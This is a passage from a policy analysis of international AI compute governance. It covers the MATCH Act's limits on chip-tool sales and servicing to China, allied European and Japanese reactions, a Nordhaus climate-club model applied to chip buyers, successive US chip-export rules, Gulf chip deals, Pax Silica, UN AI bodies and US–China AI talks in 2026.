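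The other restriction depends on the buyer. It covers any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, and all facilities of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. It also covers Chinese toolmakers, and the subsidiaries and partners of all these firms. Sponsors want to control whole companies because a firm could otherwise buy a tool for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

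The definition of servicing is equally broad and includes repairs, calibration, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. Restrictions on servicing could hurt a chipmaker quickly because its machines need regular maintenance.

For allies, the Senate bill sets out a timetable:

1. On the day the bill becomes law, US officials start talks with every allied country that makes the tools. They have 60 days to list the tools and plants in question.
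2. After 150 days the Commerce Department applies the controls to American-made tools. Officials must also certify, for each ally, either that it has adopted controls with "the same practical effect" or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine US national security.
3. Officials can extend the deadline for an ally once, by up to 90 days, if its government is taking concrete and verifiable steps to comply.
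4. If they certify that diplomacy has failed, Commerce must apply US controls to that ally's tools. It must bar sales to the listed plants, and require a US licence for servicing there, with a policy of refusing it.

Commerce would reach the foreign tools through a wider version of the foreign direct product rule, and could claim jurisdiction over any tool that contains even a trace of American content. It could lift the controls once the ally adopted its own, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its controls.

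In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a somewhat different text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. Congress, 2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Time for diplomacy | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Finding needed before US controls reach an ally's tools | The ally hasn't matched US controls, diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | The ally hasn't matched US controls |
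| Servicing at listed Chinese plants | Licence, with a policy of refusal | Licence |
| Expiry | None | Five years after enactment |

The Senate text leaves officials some room for judgement, because they could decline to certify that diplomacy had failed. Under the House text, US controls take effect automatically unless every allied supplier has matched them. An ally in a hurry would prefer the Senate's conditions, while one that wanted time to pass new regulations would prefer the House's longer deadline.

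The bill had not become law by 4 December, but its chances had improved greatly. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last approval needed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had made one concession to toolmakers, who would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

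Congress had not yet published the combined text, and press accounts differed on the deadline. The Hindustan Times reported that allies would have eight months, which matches the House version, while other outlets still reported 150 days. The change on servicing also resembles the House text.

### The sponsors' case

Supporters of the bill say that allied firms are helping China build an industry that will later replace them. IO+ reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to develop its own and eventually push ASML out of the market. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued that China can't make advanced chips without allied tools and probably won't be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

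They also argue that it is unfair that American toolmakers have given up business that ASML and Tokyo Electron can still do. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*, Moolenaar says the bill would create a level playing field for American and allied firms. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations has also endorsed the bill.

The events of 2022 to 2024 support part of this case. Negotiation did produce controls, but so slowly that Chinese firms had time to stock up. The sponsors hope a deadline will prevent a repeat, though 150 or 240 days of warning could prompt more stockpiling. Both versions of the bill address this risk by requiring officials, before they extend the deadline, to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

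### The Dutch, German and Japanese positions

The Dutch government says openly that it wants to stop the bill. Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that his focus was on making sure it didn't pass (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" (People's Daily Online, 2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*) and planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

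The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding its export controls. A foreign ministry spokesperson told POLITICO that each country is responsible for its own national security and therefore for its own export controls. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes the spokesperson calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Netherlands restricted ASML's sales in 2019, 2023 and 2024, so it can fairly claim not to oppose controls in general. But this principle also protects the country's most valuable technology company. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government cited economic risks as well as sovereignty.

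Germany joined France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden in backing the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, based on one by POLITICO. Germany also has a commercial interest, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the measures would place a disproportionate burden on European companies.

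After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered to coordinate more closely with the United States as equals. He also said that European controls were effective and had no leakage. That is hard to reconcile with China's large purchases of DUV machines, unless leakage means only unlawful sales. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, agreed to keep talking but stressed that the bill came from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*.

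Japan's position is less clear. The reports of European protests in November and December mention no similar statement from the Japanese government, although the bill would affect Tokyo Electron, which earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does. Japan is already in a trade dispute with China that began with Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks in 2025 about a possible conflict over Taiwan. In June 2026 China placed 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and another 20 on a watch list (Hsiao, 2026, *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*). In September it began requiring deposits of up to 99.2% on imports of a Japanese chip-making chemical (Jiji Press, *Japan to Assess Impact from China's Antidumping Measures*).

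Chinese retaliation could make Japan more or less willing to agree, and Japan's silence is compatible with either. Because it already faces retaliation, Japan may think it has less to lose from another round, and it probably shares more of Washington's concern about China than the Dutch do. But it may also want to avoid giving Beijing another reason to cut off materials that Japanese industry needs.

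### What ASML could lose

Estimates of ASML's exposure to China vary partly because they measure different things:

- Zhang gives China's share of ASML's total net sales as 29.1% in 2025, and about 20% expected for 2026.
- POLITICO's "nearly a third" of revenue refers to 2025 and is a loose version of the same figure.
- The Hindustan Times gives 19% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026.
- The 40% for 2024 is a share of equipment sales, so it leaves out servicing.

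China's share has therefore fallen sharply since 2024, and the best current figure is about a fifth. The German investor site aktiencheck.de reports in *ASML Aktie* that ASML expects revenue of €44 to 45 billion in 2026, a fifth of which is about €9 billion. IO+ also reports an estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but that covers only the servicing of machines in China.

The actual loss would probably be less than €9 billion a year. Aktiencheck.de reports that ASML expects demand to exceed its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, so it might sell some of the machines meant for China to other customers. The revised bill would also let ASML keep any servicing work that Washington approved. But ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines, which could cost ASML sales for much longer than a few years.

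### What makes a supplier state agree

Supplier states have agreed most readily when they feared the same country. CoCom's members all regarded the Soviet Union as a threat. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments quickly agreed on strict controls outside Wassenaar, including limits on chips. They have found it much harder to agree about China. The Center for European Policy Analysis, quoted by Freedom Bunker, points out that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that many Europeans think the Trump administration is too accommodating towards Moscow. A Dutch minister may therefore see little reason to accept economic losses for America's China policy while Washington seems less concerned about Russia.

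Who bears the costs matters almost as much. The Dutch gave up EUV sales to China in 2019, before ASML had delivered any machines there. The MATCH Act would threaten an established business worth billions of euros, and China might retaliate against the wider economy, for example by restricting exports of critical minerals. The United States could offer compensation. The Senate bill calls for "positive incentives" to get allies to cooperate, but doesn't specify or fund any. According to Just Security, Taiwan has received something more definite, a trade agreement that gives it better access to the American market and requires it to amend its export controls to incorporate the foreign direct product rule.

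Governments also need legal authority at home. The EU bases its common list of controlled goods on the multilateral regimes, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar can also delay changes to EU law. Member states can adopt national controls instead, but an item controlled in one state can move freely within the single market to another that doesn't control it. A treaty among supplier states wouldn't remove this problem unless each of them also changed its own law.

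Regulations that China adopted in April 2026 allow it to forbid firms operating there from complying with foreign rules it considers unjustified, so ASML might have to break either American or Chinese law. Just Security argues that allies could avoid this by adopting the controls themselves, because China could no longer object that a foreign state was imposing them. That may be too optimistic, because China already punishes Japan through measures of its own.

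Allies also watch whether the lead state keeps its own rule. According to IO+, the United States has asked the Netherlands to give up sales of DUV machines while allowing Nvidia to sell some AI chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complained that this "doesn't make any sense". Bromley and Maletta add that the Trump administration has bargained with export controls in trade talks with China. An ally could therefore give up sales for a common policy that Washington then abandons in a trade deal.

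The Dutch will find it harder to complain of a double standard if two bills in the defence package before Congress become law. The MATCH Act would stop a president from relaxing many of the controls on tools, at least until it expired. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Eastland reports that Nvidia has already stopped selling China the H200, the most advanced chip it could lawfully export there.

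### Whether agreement under threat counts as coordination

A sceptic could say that the MATCH Act has nothing to do with coordination. Congress would write the rule, allies would have a few months to copy it, and their companies would have to obey it whether or not the allies did. The "same practical effect" test lets an ally choose its own legal method but not a weaker policy. The House text forbids officials to use the extension to accept a weaker policy.

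By that standard, CoCom might not count either, since the Battle Act backed it. Threats and agreement often go together. The Netherlands wrote its 2024 rules under American pressure, but Dutch officials decide on the licences. A firm deadline can also help a negotiator, who can truthfully tell the other side that Congress has left him nothing to concede. Amuse on X argues the opposite, that Trump could get more from the Dutch if he were free to offer them something in return.

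Whether a government agrees out of conviction or under pressure matters most after the agreement. A government that believes in a rule has reason to investigate suspicious sales, share intelligence and suggest improvements, whereas one that signed to escape a penalty may do only what the text requires. The MATCH Act seems designed with this risk in mind, because it includes a way to reimpose US controls on an ally that later weakens its own. Pressure also gives allies a reason to reduce their dependence on the United States. France's trade minister has said that the EU will respond if firms such as ASML suffer, according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

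Grudging compliance may be enough for a ban on selling chip-making machines, because ASML makes a small number of very large machines that officials can count. Such compliance would be a weaker basis for a rule requiring governments to inspect data centres or share companies' records with one another.

It is also a threat that only the United States can make. If Britain wanted the chip-making states to sell only to buyers who respected a limit on training runs, it could not put comparable pressure on their companies. It would have to persuade those states to turn away customers all over the world, not just in China, because of a danger they don't yet agree on. Britain would have to persuade the United States among the first, because American firms design most of the chips.

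## What conditions the states that buy chips will accept

The states that make chips can decide among themselves whom to sell to. A compute rule that covers foreign data centres also needs the cooperation of buyer states, which import their AI chips or rely on foreign cloud companies. Their governments will ask what they gain by joining, what they must do in return, and what they lose by staying out. The United States has tried or drafted several sets of terms since January 2025. An economic model written for climate policy helps explain which terms attract members and which deter them.

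### Why voluntary groups stay small

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) attributes the small effect of climate agreements to free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, but most of the benefit goes to other countries. In the model, a government acting alone sets a carbon price of θ × γ, where γ is the damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the whole world and θ is the country's share of world output. A country with a tenth of world output therefore sets a price equal to a tenth of the damage. Given the real sizes of national economies, the average carbon price is about 12% of the efficient one.

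Countries that try to fix this by joining forces one at a time run into a problem, which a small example with the same structure as Nordhaus's model shows. The example has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, whoever makes it, and making q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone makes one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gets back. In a group of m countries, each member makes m units, because the group counts the benefit to all its members.

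| Members in the group | What a member gets if it stays | What it gets if it leaves and the rest carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries cooperate, each gets 50, compared with 9.5 when everyone acts alone. But a country that leaves the full group gets 81.5, because the other nine still make nine units each while it makes only one. A group of two is stable, a group of three is barely stable, and larger groups lose members. Nordhaus also finds that only groups of two or three are stable, however many identical countries there are.

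A penalty on outsiders can make a state better off joining an agreement than staying out. Nordhaus proposes that members of a climate agreement charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in producing them. If the agreed carbon price is $25 a tonne and the other rich countries have already joined, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside without a tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off inside with a 4% tariff. This is because it would lose $15.6 billion a year from the tariff as a non-member and gain $36.7 billion a year by charging it to others as a member.

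Nordhaus then ran the model for 15 regions that cover the world, with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%:

| Carbon price that members must adopt | Tariff on outsiders | Regions that join, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four, from $12.50 to $100 | 0% | None |
| $25 | 1% | 9 |
| $50 | 6% | 13 |
| $100 | Up to 10% | Never all 15 |

With a target carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff is enough to secure all the potential gains from cooperation. With a target of $100, most countries would rather pay the tariff than cut emissions that deeply, and a club with few members can't impose much of a penalty on the rest. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is therefore lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target.

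These results come from a model, and no group of governments has tried such a tariff. Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and he proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation. He also assumes that members don't pay one another to join. He argues that if members could renegotiate how to share the gains, some of them could always form a new majority and take a larger share.

### Where chips differ from carbon

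Nordhaus thinks a club works only if its members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little cost to themselves. A climate club can't exclude a country from the benefits of a stable climate, so he proposes to penalise it with tariffs. A chip supplier can refuse to sell. The United States can do this almost alone, because American firms design most AI chips and US export rules still apply to the chips abroad. Losing access to chips is also a heavier penalty than a tariff. The 4% tariff in Nordhaus's example would cost the United States about 0.1% of its annual output, whereas a country that can't buy AI chips can't build a large AI data centre.

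A tariff earns money for the countries that charge it, at least while it stays small, which is one reason Nordhaus expects them to keep charging it. But a supplier that refuses a sale loses the revenue. Buyers know that the bigger the order, the more the United States gives up by carrying out its threat to refuse it.

Being refused advanced chips also hurts some states more than others. A state with no plans for large data centres loses little, but this hardly matters for a cap on training, since such a state couldn't break the cap anyway. Refusal hurts most in ambitious states with money and electricity, which are the states a cap needs to include. China is the main exception, because it already can't lawfully buy the best chips and has its own industry to fall back on. A club built on access to American chips has little more to threaten China with, though it could offer to restore China's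 access.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The most ambitious attempt to set terms for the whole world was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It changed the existing controls on advanced chips and added one on the unpublished weights of some of the most advanced closed models. US officials sorted the world's countries into three tiers and gave most of them a quota, a system that Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes as metered access.

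| Tier | Who was in it | How many chips they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle | Most of the world, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed a security agreement with Washington |
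| Bottom | Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and Macau | Practically none |

Buyers could get round the quota in several ways. They could order up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these didn't count towards the quota. A company from a middle-tier country could, if certified, buy up to about 320,000 over two years. A certified company from a top-tier country could build data centres in the middle tier, but had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the rules were meant to keep much of the construction in the United States and to send most foreign purchases through a handful of American cloud companies.

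To be certified, an operator had to meet US standards for cybersecurity and for the physical protection of its buildings, vet its staff, screen its customers, report on its chips and reduce its reliance on suppliers from the bottom tier. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet a few of the security requirements.

The Framework regulated compute in more detail than any other global plan a government has adopted, but it fell well short of limiting training. On the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s could complete a run of 1.7×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model above the 10^26 mark while staying within its quota, provided it put most of its chips in one place. The quota instead limited how many such projects a country could have.

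Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. On the day of publication, two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally and a large buyer of American weapons, also objected. It now had to explain to investors why a data centre in Germany could have unlimited chips while one in Poland could not.

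The division made little sense inside a single market. It would also have complicated the EU's plans for several sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each, since any site in Poland or Portugal would have needed a certified operator. A middle-tier government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington, but it had no set way to reach the top tier. The 17 EU members in the middle tier could therefore have accepted every condition on offer without getting the full benefits that a country in Nordhaus's model receives once it accepts the dues.

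The quotas never took effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the administration told its officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a replacement. One of its reasons was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them. The reversal mainly hurt companies that had spent four months preparing, as Gibson Dunn had advised its clients to do.

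### The draft of March 2026

Gibson Dunn had also correctly predicted that the concerns behind the Framework would outlast the Biden administration. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that was broader than the Framework in one respect, because it had no exempt tier. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed American permission for almost all exports of AI chips, whatever the destination. According to the news aggregator Particle News, US officials denied reviving the Biden rule, which they called burdensome, overreaching and disastrous.

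Where the Framework had sorted countries, the draft sorted orders by size. The numbers refer to Nvidia's GB300, a much newer chip than the H100:

- For up to about 1,000 chips, the buyer would get a quick review, with some exemptions.
- For larger orders, which the draft divided again at 100,000 chips, the buyer would need clearance in advance and would have to be open about its operations.
- If one company was to own more than 200,000 chips in one country, that country's government would have to take part in the approval.

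The conditions for the largest orders included investment in American AI data centres as well as security guarantees. Alper and Nellis described these as alternatives, but TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reported that an allied government would have to offer both, with investment that "matched" the project, though the draft didn't set a ratio.

These terms were more generous than the Framework's, at least in quantity. A GB300 has about two and a half times the processing power of an H100, so 200,000 of them equal roughly 500,000 H100s, ten times what an ordinary middle-tier country could have bought over three years. Few companies would have reached the top step soon. TrendForce reports that the British firm Nscale planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 chips, but across four sites in the United States and Europe.

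Poland could no longer have complained about ranking below Germany, but Germany, Britain and Japan could have complained about losing their exemption. A project at the top step would also have cost about $15 billion in chips alone at the H100 price used earlier, and newer chips would bring this down only somewhat. Few buyers could then match the investment in the United States. A condition of this kind favors wealthy buyers and does not show whether they will use the chips safely.

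The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, before it took effect and about a week after the press revealed it. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) suggests that the draft may have been too burdensome for allies, but the department gave no reason. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that an official later said the discussions had only been preliminary.

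### What the Gulf states agreed to

The idea of trading chips for investment came from the Gulf. Particle News reports that the draft would have turned the arrangements behind earlier approvals for the companies G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, into general policy.

In May 2025, days after the Trump administration dropped the Framework, the United States and the Emirates announced an AI partnership that included a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as the ones they built at home. They also promised to bring their security rules closer to American ones and to keep chips from being diverted. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. Each approval was equivalent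 to nearly 90,000 H100s, well above the quota that the Framework would have given the recipient's entire country. The partnership was still active in June 2026, when Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge of economic affairs, told The National (2026) that the US remained committed to it.

These agreements regulate compute only for the companies and shipments they cover, but they are the best evidence that a state will accept demanding conditions to get chips. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia are unusual buyers, however, because they have cheap energy, enormous funds to invest abroad and a strong desire to become centres of AI. Their investments in American data centres may well also earn them a return. The conditions they accepted protect American technology and bring money to the United States. None of the published terms limits which AI models anyone may train.

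Because each deal is negotiated separately, every buyer can also hope for better terms than the last one got, so a government has reason to wait and see what others get before it signs. A similar problem led Nordhaus to leave side payments out of his club.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, has plenty of signatories and requires very little of them. Seven states signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some lists add other states that attended, and Digital Policy Alert counts eight founding partners, but the official text, the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), lists seven.

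The signatories declare a shared vision of closer economic partnership and encourage joint work in areas ranging from minerals and energy to chips and advanced AI models. They say it is important to cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology, and they intend to act against unfair trade practices "as appropriate". The nearest thing to a benefit is their promise to "endeavor to provide access" to AI technology for trusted partners. The text does not regulate compute. It sets no quantity of chips, does not require members to control any exports, and has no penalty for a member that ignores it.

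Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers called Pax Silica a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. It could become one, but more of the five states that can cut a country off from the most advanced chips would need to sign its declaration. Of those five, only the United States, Japan and South Korea have signed. Taiwan takes part without signing, as the Lowy Institute notes, and so does the Netherlands.

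Membership nevertheless grew quickly. India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. In June the European Commission signed for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and ten more countries signed in the same week, including Germany, Portugal, Argentina and Kazakhstan. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Nordhaus's model would predict this growth, because countries have no reason to stay out of a group with no dues. It would also predict that members mostly go on doing what they would have done anyway.

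Thirty-five countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement around the same time. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI. A government that signed the statement would find it awkward to propose a limit on training runs to the same partners a year later.

On 15 November 2026 a smaller group went further with the San Francisco Declaration, signed by Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) gives the text, which defines "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" and calls protecting them a shared endeavour. The definition of sensitive technologies covers goods, software, materials and know-how that would give hostile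 actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. This definition could introduce an export-control list, but the declaration doesn't list specific items. The signatories plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chains and security but not limits on training.

The EU had not signed even this mild text by mid-November, though the Italian press expected it to do so within days, together with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e "dichiarazione di San Francisco"* notes that the accord is non-binding and allocates no money or production capacity. It also reports that officials in Brussels had complained of vague definitions, worried about the EU's freedom to make its own rules, and disliked the word "superintelligence". The US government now uses that word for all AI under an order from President Trump, as Business Standard's *India,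 US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) explains, and a footnote in the declaration lets other signatories read the term as "artificial intelligence".

Few members of Pax Silica, if any, seem to have given up anything because they signed. Germany, Portugal and Sweden had joined by July, and in November all three backed the Netherlands against the MATCH Act. Singapore and Kazakhstan also belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China leads. The US has told states in a letter to choose, which suggests that belonging to both may become harder.

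The Philippines has come closest to making a real sacrifice. It agreed to host a 4,000-acre industrial zone under the initiative, and farmers' groups have protested against losing the land. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law, with diplomatic immunity for American staff, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied that Washington had sought immunity. Whoever is right, the Philippine government was willing to offer land but not jurisdiction. Foreign inspection of a data centre would raise the same concern about jurisdiction, so a government that proposes it should expect a similar reaction.

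### Whether access can buy lasting agreement

The case for using chips as an incentive starts from the fact that buyers have few alternatives. If the Nvidia chips that the Emirates alone may import in a year were all GB300s, they would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Most of that output will probably stay in China. A government that wants a large AI industry in the next few years therefore has to deal with American suppliers.

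A state that buys chips has to keep dealing with its suppliers, because chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A buyer that breaks its promises therefore risks losing its next order. A supplier that sells in instalments can check how the buyer used the first delivery before it ships the second. Few promises between governments are so simple to enforce, and the buyer doesn't have to accept foreign courts or a new international body.

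Opponents answer that buyers who feel insecure will look for other suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that the Framework would encourage middle-tier countries to turn to China. He had a commercial interest in saying so. Chinese suppliers could not have met much of that demand, so the warning looks exaggerated for the next two or three years.

It is more convincing over a longer period, and China isn't the only alternative. Shortly before the EU joined Pax Silica, the Commission adopted a package on technological sovereignty that included a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's semiconductor supply. When the March draft became public, *Washington* (2026), in the trade publication Capacity, presented it as a threat to other countries' digital sovereignty. Europe would probably have wanted a larger chip industry anyway, but American restrictions give supporters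 of spending on one a better argument. Each factory that opens outside the reach of US controls reduces what the US can offer or threaten later.

The damage comes largely from how often the terms change. The US government adopted the Framework in January 2025, dropped it in May, circulated a broader replacement in February 2026, withdrew that in March, and had a new licensing rule by November. Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*, called the March withdrawal the administration's latest "backpedaling". All but the first of these changes came under one president, so a buyer can't protect itself just by waiting for the next election.

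A state that accepts American conditions in order to buy chips faces what economists call a hold-up problem. It spends years and billions of dollars on buildings, power lines and staff that are useless without chips. The supplier can then demand more, and the buyer has no good way to refuse. A sensible government foresees this and builds less, asks for better terms at the start, or pays extra for a second source.

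Supplier states could reduce the problem by accepting obligations too. For example, they could promise in a treaty to deliver an agreed number of chips over several years to any buyer that meets published conditions, and let members challenge a refusal. None of the American designs included such a promise. The Framework and the March draft were regulations that Washington could cancel on its own, and the signatories of Pax Silica only agree to try. A British minister who wanted buyer states to accept a limit on training runs could not make the promise instead, because Britain has few chips to supply.

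## Whether a global agreement is within reach

A cap on training at 10^26 FLOP needs China's consent, because China already has enough chips to exceed it. Governments that want China included usually call for a global agreement, but they use the term to mean three different things. One is a United Nations process open to every state. Another is a deal between the United States and China that other states join later. The most ambitious is a treaty that binds every state capable of training the most advanced models.

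By early December 2026 the UN had a panel to study AI and a forum to discuss it. The United States and China had promised each other talks, warnings about serious incidents and undefined "joint guardrails". The treaty existed only as a draft by researchers, and none of this limited anyone's use of compute.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in an August 2025 resolution. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who do not represent their governments. They summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI in an annual report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments, companies and others discuss how to govern AI. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New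 York in 2027.

The panel could review the evidence on training limits, and a government could raise the subject at the Dialogue, but neither body can set a threshold, inspect a data centre or oblige a state to do anything. The resolution also confines both to non-military AI, which excludes much of what worries Washington and Beijing, since the United States defends its chip controls largely on military grounds.

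Other international forums have produced equally weak commitments. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) surveys their work up to mid-2025 and describes the results as soft law, meaning promises without legal force. By 2024 governments, companies and international bodies had adopted hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, yet a UN advisory body found no comprehensive global framework among them. Only a few states regularly took part in the most important discussions.

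A scientific panel can still help governments reach a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed a climate convention two years later, although the convention set no binding limits on emissions. If the AI panel reported broad agreement that very large training runs were dangerous, a government that opposed a limit would find it harder to justify its position. But the states with the most compute would still have to consent, and the United States has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

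### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. A few weeks before the Beijing meeting, the American developer Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could find security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The announcement helped put AI on the agenda, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). Trump said afterwards that the two had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails", but didn't say which ones.

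US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the morning of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that this was China's position too; Xi told his hosts that AI must always remain under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). Afterwards the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military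 crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, but the leaders still agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". He gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). He also told NBC that they favoured guardrails at least "on a minimal basis" but hadn't gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*).

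The two governments describe these meetings differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Possible guardrails; a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another session by November; a channel for serious incidents | A first dialogue within the trade talks; a channel for AI incidents |
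| Shenzhen, November | "Joint guardrails"; humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI | More communication and coordination on safety risks; AI always under human control |

The Chinese wording for November, from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is compatible with the American account but commits China to much less, since a government could claim to keep AI under human control whatever models it trains. Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, noticed a similar gap between the two accounts of the Beijing summit, where both governments claimed to want stability but meant different things by it.

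Because the AI dialogue began inside the trade talks, a trade dispute could interrupt it. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### The incident channel and the military understanding

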